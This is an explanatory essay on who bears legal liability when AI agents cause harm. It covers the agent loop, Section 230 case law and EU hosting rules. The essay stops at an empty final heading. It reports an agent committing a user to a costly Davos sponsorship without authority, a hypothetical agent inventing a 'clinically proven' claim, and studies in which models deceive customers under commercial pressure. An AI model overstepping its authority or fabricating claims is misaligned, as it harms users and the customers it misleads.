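# AI agents as neutral tools or active contributors to harm

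## How an AI agent turns a request into actions, and who is involved

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person, uses a language model to plan the steps, and carries them out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, book travel and run advertising. Because the user leaves most of the steps to the agent, it can cause harm that the user did not ask for and that the company behind it did not foresee. This raises the question of who is responsible for the harm.

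Older technology seldom raised the question in this form. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), a legal analysis, tort law (the law of civil wrongs and compensation) approaches AI by considering how much control the user has over the output and how well the developer can foresee the system's uses and harms. If either is strong, courts can usually assign responsibility. With an agent, both may be weak, and Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) starts from that case.

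One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to sleep. Overnight the agent wrote to people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had not wanted a sponsorship, and the company that built the agent presumably had not considered Davos at all.

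### The agent loop

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" instead of following a fixed script. A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program sends the model the user's goal, some standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the history of the run so far. The model's output can then include a request to use a tool, for example to search for a phrase, run a command or send a message. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers, calls each round trip a turn. The turns continue until the model produces an output with no tool request or the run hits a limit.

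In the guide's example, a person asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. In the first turn the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the next it reads the file and the tests. It then edits the file, runs the tests again, sees them pass, and reports the repair in one sentence. The person gave one instruction, and the model supplied the subgoals (see what fails, find out why, change it, check) and chose a tool for each, using every result to choose the next step. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls this way.

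An agent differs from an ordinary automated script mostly because it can revise its plan. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the plan had no step for that. The agent might stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy, then carry on with what it finds there. That is a good revision, but nothing in the loop itself prevents a bad one, such as splitting the hotel bill into two smaller claims. When the program blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

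What an agent can do depends on more than the model. Anthropic lists three other components: the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the files, websites and systems the agent can access). Whoever sets up the agent can let some tools run freely, block others, or add a confirmation gate, where the agent must describe a planned action and wait for a person's approval.

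In what follows, verbs like "choose" and "try" are shorthand for computational processes and do not attribute human-like intention or consciousness to AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses such words in the same way.

A chatbot stops one stage earlier than an agent. In Yao's comparison, a model asked to draft an email produces text, and the person decides whether to send it. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight to a conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and complete the purchase without further input. Staufer and colleagues note that a chatbot often does damage when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, while an agent can do the damage directly. But a single product can be both chatbot and agent. ChatGPT Agent answers questions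 and acts on websites through the same window, and its users may not anticipate which requests will set off real transactions.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made by Anthropic customers' agents. About 73 per cent of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. These are estimates that Claude itself made from one company's traffic, and close to half the calls were for software engineering. The figures also count calls rather than jobs, so an agent that runs forty harmless searches and then sends one mass email adds forty-one calls to the total, though only the email affects the people who receive it.

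### The parties

The *developer* builds the model or the agent and supplies it to others. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work for their own purposes, and the *user* is the person who gives it the task. A *third party* is someone the agent harms who neither supplied nor instructed it. The EU's AI Act also assigns duties by role, including to "providers" (roughly, developers) and "deployers", according to a 2026 article on agent liability by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

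One person or company can fill several roles. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer to sort out the household bills is both user and deployer. An airline that builds an agent, sells it to other airlines and uses it to handle refunds on its own website is both developer and deployer, and the passenger who requests a refund is the user.

Companies can also share a role. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent and the model it runs on, but HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot's customers then fill in templates that determine what each agent does and what triggers it. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of the platform and the business using it. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model. This arrangement is typical, since nearly all the agents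 in the survey by Staufer and colleagues run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. "The developer" may therefore be two companies, and the knowledge needed to prevent a harm may be divided among them and the deployer.

### The food supplement example

In a hypothetical case, a seller of a food supplement gives an agent a single instruction to raise sales on a budget of $500. The agent has a browser, a web-hosting account, the seller's customer list and a payment card. It researches rival products and writes an advertisement stating that the supplement is clinically proven to lower blood pressure. The agent has made this up, as nobody has run such a trial and nothing the seller supplied mentions blood pressure. The agent then builds a web page around the advertisement, emails the seller's customers and spends the $500 on advertising space. The seller reads none of this material before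 it goes out. A customer believes the claim, stops taking prescribed tablets and falls ill.

The seller is both the user and the deployer, the company that supplied the agent is the developer, and the customer is the third party. Some of the agent's steps produce an *artifact*, such as a text or a web page, that remains after the step ends. Other steps are *actions*, which affect the world outside the run.

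| Step | Artifact or action |
|---|---|
| Researching rivals | Action: the agent opens other companies' web pages |
| Writing the advertisement | Artifact: a text containing the invented medical claim |
| Building the web page | Artifact, followed by an action when the page goes online |
| Emailing the customer list | Action, which delivers an artifact to the customers |
| Spending the $500 | Action: money leaves the seller's account |

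The advertisement contains the false claim, but it would have hurt nobody if it had never left the seller's hard drive. The *harmful step*, the particular act or artifact through which the harm occurred, could be either the writing or the emailing, and it may matter a good deal which one a court looks at.

AI models have invented such claims in simulations. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) placed eight models in simulated sales and advice roles and varied the commercial pressure in their instructions, from none up to an order to treat revenue as the only metric and leave out caveats. Under the strongest pressure, six of the eight actively harmed or deceived the customer in 17 to 41 per cent of scenarios, while GPT-5.2 did so in 2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. The most common failure was fabrication, including baseless assurances that a product was "clinically tested"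 or "doctor recommended". The seller's instruction in the supplement example is much milder, so the rates for those six models probably overstate the risk there.

Training a model to sell can also make it more likely to misrepresent products. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models on the preferences of simulated shoppers. The share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent in one model and from 0.9 to as much as 1.4 per cent in the other, despite instructions to stay truthful. These rates are low, but an agent that writes a few hundred advertisements would still produce several false ones.

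Ignorance might explain some of this, since a model can be wrong about a product. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a test designed to rule that out. The researchers first checked that each of eighteen models could correctly state what a customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to deny the customer's claim, without telling it to lie. Some models rarely made false statements, while others made them across several kinds of business. The difference between models seems to come from something the seller does not control. If the same instruction produces an honest advertisement from one developer's model and a false one from another's, the seller's words cannot fully explain the false advertisement.

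### Negligence, strict liability and immunity

If the customer sues, the most flexible claim is *negligence*, or liability for carelessness. California's Civil Code, as quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, describes it as "want of ordinary care or skill". The customer would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the illness. The customer might argue that the seller let an agent write to customers without anyone checking the text, or that the developer tested the agent poorly. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard to change, so supervising an agent loosely may look reasonable today but negligent once better practices become common.

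*Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. Here it would mainly be used against the maker of a defective product, who can owe compensation however carefully the product was made. The customer must still prove the defect. If the complaint concerns the design, US courts are likely to ask whether a safer design was feasible, so some of the argument is still about reasonableness. It is also unsettled how far an agent counts as a product, because product liability law developed around physical goods.

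*Immunity* bars a claim even if the defendant was reckless, often before a court has examined the defendant's conduct. This differs from not being at fault, which means that the conduct met the standard the law required. A company that loses an immunity is therefore not automatically liable, but the customer can now argue the case.

The customer cannot sue the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that it has no money to pay damages and cannot appear in court. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law treats AI systems as objects, for which only persons (including companies) can be liable, such as owners, makers and users. Some scholars speak of a "responsibility gap" when a highly autonomous object causes harm and cannot itself answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the law must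 place those duties on someone else, such as the deployer.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. It denies this defense to both the seller and the developer but, as Yao observes, does not specify how courts should divide responsibility between them.

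### Four questions in one

"Whose doing was it?" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

*Who made it?* concerns the artifact. The seller did not write the words "clinically proven"; they came from a model that the developer had trained or bought. *Who did it?* concerns the action. A program used a tool to email the seller's customers for the seller's business, without the seller touching the tool. *Who chose it?* concerns how a medical claim was selected from all the ways to sell a supplement. The seller chose the goal and the budget, but perhaps no person chose the claim. *Who must pay?* can only be answered by naming people or organisations, and the law can settle it without clear answers to the other three questions.

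None of this is unique to AI. A copywriter writes a leaflet, a delivery firm distributes it, the shop owner chooses its message, and an insurer who has never seen it may pay for the damage. Yao similarly separates payment from responsibility, since insurance deals with who pays but leaves open who is responsible and why. With an AI agent, though, possibly no human made the choice. In Heyneman's case, the agent negotiated and picked the sponsorship as the route to Davos, and he still got the bill. "I never asked for that" was a fair reply about the choice, but it did not settle who had to pay.

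## Passive conduit and material contributor in internet law

Courts had to decide when a company is liable for harm caused by other people's words on its service long before AI agents existed. Under US internet law, courts settle many of these disputes by placing the company in one of two roles. A *passive conduit* transmits or stores what other people provide without shaping it. A *material contributor* adds to what makes the content or conduct unlawful, rather than just making it possible. In the food supplement example, the email provider that carries the agent's messages is a passive conduit, since it would have carried an honest advertisement the same way. Whoever supplied the words "clinically proven" made a material contribution, because those words make the advertisement false.

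### Carriers, distributors and publishers

The roles of passive conduit and material contributor are older than the internet. Judge Matey traces their history in a separate opinion in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Telegraph companies were ordinarily not liable for the messages they carried. An operator who transmitted "John is a crook" could not tell whether that was true. A company that knew a message was harmful could be liable, though this was rare. Much the same rule applied to railways when a passenger took the train to commit a crime.

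Defamation law held a *distributor*, such as a bookshop or library, liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. A *publisher*, such as a newspaper, was liable whether it knew or not. Newspapers choose and edit what they print, but a bookseller cannot read every book in stock.

CompuServe ran online discussion forums and did not review the material before it appeared. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared the company to a library and released it from liability. Prodigy, a competitor, marketed itself as a family service and deleted some messages for offensiveness or "bad taste". In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court held that this made Prodigy a publisher, responsible even for the libels it had missed. Prodigy was receiving more than 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all. After the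 two rulings, online services could reduce their risk of liability by not screening messages at all.

### What Section 230 provides

Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, codified as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under its central provision, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, any website, app or other system that gives many users access to a server. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

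A company can be both a content provider and a service. A newspaper's website, for example, is the content provider for its own articles but only the service for its readers' comments. The protection therefore applies to particular content, so a company may have it for one paragraph on a page but not for the next. A separate provision covers services that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. The protection does not apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property law or some sex trafficking claims.

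In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court extended Section 230 beyond the dispute that prompted it, holding that the statute also barred distributor liability. Most other courts followed. A US service that knows about a defamatory post and leaves it up is therefore usually protected, although a bookshop that knowingly sold a defamatory book would not be. Judge Matey considers this a misreading because "publisher" and "distributor" meant different things when Congress passed the statute. The history supports him, but *Zeran* remains the prevailing view.

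Under the statute's definition of a content provider, a service loses its protection for content that it helped to *develop*. The statute does not define development, which makes the rule hard to apply because almost any website arranges, formats or promotes what its users write.

### The material contribution test

The leading case on this distinction is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard it *en banc*, with eleven judges instead of the usual three. The website matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. Before using it, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then their preferences in a roommate on the same points. They picked most of these answers from menus, and the form ended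 with an empty box for "Additional Comments". The company turned the answers into profile pages and used them to filter searches and email alerts, so a gay man would not receive alerts about a room whose owner wanted only straight men.

Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the company was doing online what a housing broker may not do in person. The court assessed each feature of the site separately. The company had written the compulsory questions, so they were its own content. The profile pages were a joint product because subscribers chose the answers, but the company supplied the options and refused service to anyone who would not choose. The filters used the same criteria to hide listings, so the company lost protection for them too.

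The court reached the opposite result on the comments box, although some comments were far uglier than anything in the menus. Subscribers demanded roommates of a particular race or ruled out those of a particular religion. But the company had only invited subscribers to write a paragraph or two about themselves and what they wanted, and it published what they wrote unedited. It had not asked for discriminatory statements and could not have found them without reading every essay.

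The Ninth Circuit drew a general rule from this. A website helps to develop unlawful content "if it contributes materially to the alleged ...". To apply the rule, a court identifies what allegedly makes the content or conduct unlawful and who supplied it. If the service created that element, required it or introduced it by editing, the service is a contributor and loses its protection. If the user alone supplied it, the protection remains, even though the content might never have reached anyone without the service. A *neutral tool* is a feature that serves both lawful and unlawful uses, with anything unlawful coming from the user.

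The judges added several hypothetical cases, which make the rule easier to see beside the facts of the real one.

| What the service does | Source of the alleged illegality | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes subscribers state their sex, orientation and family status | Service and subscriber | No |
| Hides listings on the basis of those answers | Service | No |
| Offers an empty comments box | Subscriber | Yes |
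| Runs an ordinary search engine, where someone types "white roommate" | Person searching | Yes |
| Corrects the spelling of a libelous post | Author of the post | Yes |
| Deletes "not" from a statement that someone "did not steal the artwork" | Editor | No |

The amount of work a service does is therefore a poor guide to whether it is protected. An editor can correct two hundred spelling mistakes in a libel and remain protected, but loses protection by removing the word "not" if that makes a statement libelous. Suppose the supplement seller's draft advertisement admitted that the product was "not clinically proven" to lower blood pressure, and the agent dropped the "not" while shortening it. The seller would still have written nearly every word, but the agent's edit would have made the claim false.

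Roommates.com also argued that each subscriber took the last step before publication by submitting the form. The court doubted this and thought it irrelevant anyway, since a cinema projectionist who starts the film is not its only producer. The same reasoning could apply to a confirmation gate, where a seller who clicks "approve" on an advertisement takes the last step but did not necessarily supply the false claim in it.

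Three judges dissented on the profiles and filters. Judge McKeown, writing for them, objected that sorting and matching are what interactive websites do, and that the statute lists tools that "filter", "choose" and "organize" among the services it covers. She also accused the majority of confusing whether the company had protection with whether it had broken housing law. Her objection has some force, because the majority accepted that the same activity might count as development in one lawsuit and not in another, depending on what the plaintiff alleges to be illegal. A company designing a menu therefore cannot always predict how a court will classify it. The majority responded that courts should resolve close cases in favor of protection, so that websites would not suffer "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

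The court had not initially decided whether Roommates.com had broken any housing law. The company eventually won in 2012, when the court held that those laws did not apply to choosing a roommate in a shared home.

Courts still decide cases using this test. In March 2026, a California federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over scam investment ads on Meta's platforms because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the ads, according to *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026).

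### Recommendations as neutral tools

Roommates.com's menus were fixed and anyone could read them. A recommendation system is harder to classify, because the company writes none of the content but its software determines who sees it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc.* (2019) concerned Experience Project, an anonymous social network with groups on subjects from dogs to heroin. Its algorithms analyzed users' posts to recommend groups, and the site emailed users about new posts in groups where they were active. Wesley Greer asked in a heroin group where he could buy the drug. The site notified him when a dealer posted there, and Greer bought heroin that turned out to contain fentanyl. He died the next day. His mother argued that the recommendations and alerts were the company's own editorial decisions, which would make it a content provider.

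The court disagreed. It treated the features as tools for passing on what others had written, "not content in and of themselves". Greer wrote his own request and the dealer wrote his own reply, and the company did not require either of them to mention drugs. The judges thought the site most resembled the empty comments box.

The ruling relied heavily on the word "neutral", but the court did not define it. Goldman, in *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit*, welcomes the result but worries that, because publishing is never neutral, a later court could decide that any publisher fails the standard. He suspects the judges meant that a neutral site handles legal and illegal content identically. A note in the Golden Gate University Law Review, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, also supports the outcome and criticizes the court for not defining the term.

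On Goldman's reading, Experience Project was clearly neutral, since its software would recommend a heroin group to a heroin user just as it would recommend a dog group to a dog owner. This seems the most workable meaning of "neutral", but it was developed for systems that sort existing posts. An agent that invents medical claims as readily for mattresses as for supplements also treats its subjects alike, yet it would be hard to call those claims neutral.

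The Ninth Circuit went further in *Doe v. Grindr Inc* (February 2025, published by FindLaw). A 15-year-old boy had told Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, that he was over 18. The app matched him with four men, and he alleged that each of them raped him. He sued over the product's design, including its use of location data to match users. The court held that Section 230 barred the claim because Grindr could have met the alleged duty only by monitoring communications and blocking adults' messages to minors. It described the matching features as neutral, as in *Dyroff*.

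The boy's lawyers had relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court allowed a design claim against Snapchat. Snapchat let users display their driving speed over a photo or video, and its reward system allegedly encouraged them to drive dangerously fast. Snap could have changed this design without screening users' messages. So design claims can proceed despite Section 230 in the Ninth Circuit, but not where the proposed safer design amounts to screening what users send each other.

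### Recommendations as the company's own speech

The Third Circuit reached a different result in *Anderson*. TikTok's software had placed a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, on the personal feed of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. She imitated it and died. Her mother sued TikTok for recommending the video and did not claim that the company had made it.

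The majority began with *Moody v. NetChoice*, a First Amendment decision the Supreme Court had issued a few weeks earlier. The Court had reasoned that a platform produces its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own editorial judgment. The Third Circuit concluded that such selection must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230, so the recommendation was not information provided by another and the claim could proceed. The judges acknowledged that they might be departing from other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit in *Dyroff*.

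The judges limited their ruling to a video that TikTok had recommended without any specific request from the child. They wrote that TikTok might have looked more like a "repository" of other people's content if she had found the video with the search function, but they did not decide that case.

*Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024) attacks the decision in *Anderson v. TikTok*, and the court's main inference is open to doubt. Publishers have always selected and arranged content, and Prodigy did something close to this when it removed messages to suit families. If every editorial selection is first-party speech outside the statute, Section 230 protects little beyond unsorted storage. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) approves of the result but not the court's reasoning.

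Judge Matey would instead have protected TikTok from liability for hosting the video, but not for knowingly continuing to distribute it or for targeting it at a child. This approach avoids the problem with *Moody* but requires a court to abandon *Zeran*.

For agents, the limit concerning search may matter more than the speech theory. A search box returns matches for what the user typed. The supplement seller typed only an instruction to raise sales, and the agent chose the audience, medium and message. The comparison with a repository becomes weaker as the request becomes less specific.

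### A defense to liability, but no right to avoid trial

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230, which judges commonly call an "immunity", is a defense to liability and not an immunity from suit (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), No. 24-7032). The ruling settles the question at least for the western states. State attorneys general, school districts and individuals were suing over social media features that allegedly encourage addiction in young people. A district judge had allowed many of the claims to continue, and Meta appealed before any trial. The panel dismissed the appeal.

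Immunity from suit is a right not to stand trial, whatever the defendant did. A wrongful trial destroys that right, so the law allows an immediate appeal. A defense to liability is a reason the defendant should not lose, and an appeal after judgment can correct a mistake about it. The panel found no express guarantee against trial in Section 230, though Congress had written such guarantees into other statutes. The Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

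A judge can still dismiss a covered claim at the outset, as happened in *Grindr*. But companies that lose this first argument must now ordinarily go through the exchange of evidence and the trial before an appeals court reviews the point, unless the trial judge permits an earlier appeal. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reported that the first trial kept its date, with jury selection due that same week. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, noted in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the judges had avoided ruling on the merits of the Section 230 dispute.

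The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the result absurd and contrary to the court's earlier rulings. *Roommates.com* gives the complaint some support, since the majority wanted to spare websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". A company that expects to win on appeal may now settle because it cannot afford to wait. But the argument from the statute's wording seems stronger, because a right to avoid trial altogether is rare and Congress did not write one into Section 230. Under the ruling, an AI agent's developer in California can no longer use a weak Section 230 argument to get a long delay before plaintiffs can demand internal records.

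### The European rules

EU law has separate protections for three activities instead of one general defense. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 introduced these protections, and the Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps them.

*Mere conduit* covers transmitting a user's information or providing access to a network. The provider must not initiate the transmission, select its receiver, or select or modify the information. *Caching* covers automatic, temporary copies that make transmission more efficient. *Hosting* covers storing information at a user's request. A host is protected until it learns of illegal content, and it keeps that protection only if it then acts quickly to remove or block the content. A US platform that ignores a complaint about a libel generally keeps its protection under *Zeran*, whereas a European host that ignores a well-founded complaint risks losing it.

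A host can also lose protection by playing an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a dispute over trademark infringement by sellers on the auction site, the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace plays such a role when it optimizes the presentation of particular offers or promotes them. Storing offers and setting general terms of service are not enough. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a pair of copyright cases, the court held that automatic indexing, a search function and recommendations based on users' preferences do not by themselves show that a platform knows about specific illegal uploads.

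The European and American tests can therefore diverge on the same facts. Suppose a marketplace improves the headlines for a seller's handbags without knowing the bags are counterfeit. A US court applying *Roommates.com* would consider whether the marketplace contributed to the illegality, and a better headline may not count. A European court would consider the marketplace's control over the offer, which helping with presentation tends to establish. Trademark claims fall outside Section 230, so the comparison works better for other kinds of unlawful listing.

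Data protection law narrows the European safe harbor further. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. The Court of Justice held that the site's operator was responsible, as a *controller*, for the personal data in the advertisement. The operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent. The hosting exemption did not excuse it from these duties. In Europe, quick removal may therefore not be enough for a deployer whose agent publishes details about real people, even if the deployer only hosts someone else's text.

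The conditions for mere conduit status are a useful checklist for agents. The supplement agent fails two of them because it initiated the mailing and composed the message, although the seller supplied the list of recipients. The email provider that relayed the mailing neither initiated it nor composed the message.

### Whether the protection covers actions at all

All these rules concern information, but an agent can also make payments, book services and delete data. The US statute applies when a claim treats a company as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If an agent spends $500 of someone's money without permission, the payment itself causes the loss, whether or not anyone reads any information.

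The Ninth Circuit's *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019) is the best authority for leaving such actions outside Section 230. Santa Monica had prohibited most short-term holiday rentals and barred rental platforms from completing bookings for unregistered properties. HomeAway and Airbnb argued that this would force them to do publishers' work by monitoring their hosts' listings and removing the unlawful ones. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, backed the platforms in *Chris Cox and Netchoice Amicus*.

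The court ruled for the city because the duty was to refuse certain transactions. A platform could comply without removing any listings by checking each booking request against the city's register. Although each booking depended on a listing, the court did not treat booking as publishing. It accepted that the platforms would probably remove listings they could not book, but regarded this as a business decision.

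A federal trial court had taken the same view of a San Francisco ordinance three years earlier. Tushnet (2016) recounts in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City and County of San Francisco* that the platforms could be liable only for their own conduct in providing a booking service for an unregistered home and charging for it. The judges in *Dyroff* likewise explained that HomeAway and Airbnb had faced liability for facilitating unlicensed bookings, not for what the listings contained.

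The case for treating an agent's actions in this way is, if anything, stronger than it is for a booking platform, because the platform waits for a guest to press a button, while an agent may choose the property, accept the terms and pay. Complying with a duty not to book an unlicensed flat, or not to spend a customer's money without authority, does not require reviewing anyone's published words.

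A developer's best reply is that software can act only by sending information. An agent books a room by transmitting a form, and the name, dates and card number all come from the user. The U.S. Code's protection covers makers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that transmit and organize it. Congress apparently foresaw software that acts on a user's behalf. On this view, the developer resembles a telegraph company that relays a customer's order to sell shares. *Grindr* also supports the developer, because the statute applied there even though the injuries were physical and the claim concerned product design.

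The reply works for some steps. An agent that forwards the user's own letter unchanged is close to a carrier, and a legal claim over the letter's contents would treat the developer as its publisher. The reply also works for some deletions, because withdrawing a post is a traditional editorial function and the provision on good-faith removal expressly covers restricting access to objectionable material. An agent that clears abusive comments from a forum therefore has a reasonable case for protection, but one that erases a company's customer records while cleaning up its server does not.

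The reply is much weaker for most payments and bookings. The list of tools helps determine which companies count as protected services, but a company on the list must still show that the particular claim treats it as a publisher of another's information. TikTok relied on the same list in *Anderson* to defend its recommendations, and Judge Matey rejected the argument. The user also does not supply all the information in an agent's transaction. Heyneman supplied the wish to speak at Davos, but not the acceptance of the sponsorship. The duty proposed in *Grindr* would have required the company to screen messages between users, whereas a duty to obtain approval before spending money would not.

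None of these decisions involved an AI agent, so a court could still extend Section 230 or narrow it further. If judges follow *HomeAway*, they will classify each claim by the duty the defendant allegedly breached, so the statute may cover one claim about an agent's action but not another. When the supplement agent emails the seller's customers, a claim that the message was false concerns published information, and Section 230 may apply if someone other than the defendant provided the falsehood. A claim that the agent had no permission to use the customer list concerns the use of the list and doesn't depend on whether the email was true.

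## Whether generated text and images are the company's own

Section 230 protects a company only against claims over information that someone else provided. If the customer in the food supplement example sues over the advertisement, the developer has to show that another person provided the words "clinically proven", and the seller never typed them. A plaintiff who wants to treat the words as the developer's own could argue as follows:

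1. The user supplied only a request.
2. The system responded with new words or images.
3. The unlawful element lies in what the system added.
4. What the system adds counts as the work of the company behind it.

Conclusion: the company contributed materially to the illegality, so Section 230 does not protect it for that content.

Attributing generated text to an AI system does not by itself attribute it to the company, though this is easy to overlook. Roommates.com's staff wrote its menus, so the menus were obviously the company's, but no employee of an AI developer writes the sentences that its model produces.

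### Two rulings on Meta's advertising tools

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court for northern California decided two cases about investment scams advertised on Facebook and Instagram. Both involved "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which criminals talk up a cheap stock and sell their own shares to the people they persuade. Meta's Section 230 defense failed in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* but succeeded in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, the scam-ad dismissal mentioned in the previous section.

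The *Bouck* plaintiffs had clicked on advertisements for investment groups and been taken to WhatsApp chats, where scammers persuaded them to buy a Chinese penny stock that became nearly worthless. Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* describes one ad in which Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, appears to promote free training with "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30 to 40 per cent.

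The plaintiffs blamed three of Meta's tools for advertisers. Flexible Format selects an ad's images and layout and where each viewer will see it. Dynamic Creative combines pictures, videos and text into different versions of an ad. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter the ad itself. It can change an image's background, write new versions of the text for different audiences and insert a button that opens a WhatsApp group. According to the complaint, the scammers used the tools to run many versions of their ads, including at least 86 featuring Subramanian.

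Judge Seeborg reasoned that the alleged illegality lay in the false statements that induced people to click, so if Meta's AI had written some of them, Meta had helped to create the fraud. He relied on a Reuters reporter's test, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces the opinion's account of it. The reporter told Advantage+ Creative that he wanted an ad asking whether people were interested in making 10 per cent a week. The tool produced ads with that question and others with new wording, which the judge called "patently fraudulent" and "all Meta".

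Sorting the wording by who supplied it gives a less tidy result.

| Wording | Supplied by | Does it add to the deception? |
|---|---|---|
| "10% weekly returns" | Reporter | Yes. Compounded for a year, this would turn $1,000 into about $142,000 |
| "living paycheck to paycheck" | Tool | No. It makes no claim about the investment |
| "steady weekly income" | Tool | Yes. It presents the returns as reliable |
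| "our proven system" | Tool | Yes. The reporter had mentioned no system and no proof |

The reporter supplied the most absurd promise, but the tool added a false claim of its own, which is enough under the *Roommates.com* test. The experiment can't establish which words the tool wrote for these particular scammers, and some of the 86 versions may have differed only in layout or background. At trial the plaintiffs would have needed evidence of the wording the tool generated, but at this early stage they only had to make a plausible allegation.

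Judge Seeborg also relied on *Forrest v. Meta Platforms* (2024), from the same court. Scammers had impersonated Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, in ads for sham cryptocurrency investments. Forrest alleged that Meta's tools determined what the finished ads looked like and automatically optimized them to attract more interest. The court found a factual dispute over Meta's role and let the case continue. Seeborg read *Forrest* as accepting that optimizing an ad's appearance could be a sufficient contribution, and considered the *Bouck* allegations stronger because they involved newly written text.

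His reading of *Forrest* is hard to reconcile with *Roommates.com*. A better layout may help a lie deceive more people, but it doesn't make the lie any more false, just as correcting the spelling of a libel doesn't make it more libelous. The generated text is a much stronger basis for the decision.

In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs argued that Meta became a co-developer of the fraud by using machine learning to show the ads to the people most likely to respond. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* reports that one of the promoted stocks lost 90 per cent of its market value within minutes. Judge Seeborg found that the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements. Citing *Dyroff* and *Grindr*, he called Meta's targeting tools neutral and its amplification of the ads "nothing more than an averment of facilitation".

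The two cases make an unusually good comparison because the same judge decided them on the same day, and they involved the same defendant and type of fraud. A company can lose its protection by writing part of the lie, but not by finding an audience for it. However, the cases may differ only in what the plaintiffs alleged, since the *Suddeth* scammers may have used Advantage+ Creative too. The law firm Finnegan notes that the judge let the *Suddeth* plaintiffs amend their complaint, and suggests *Bouck* as a guide for doing so.

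### How the winning theory lost the case

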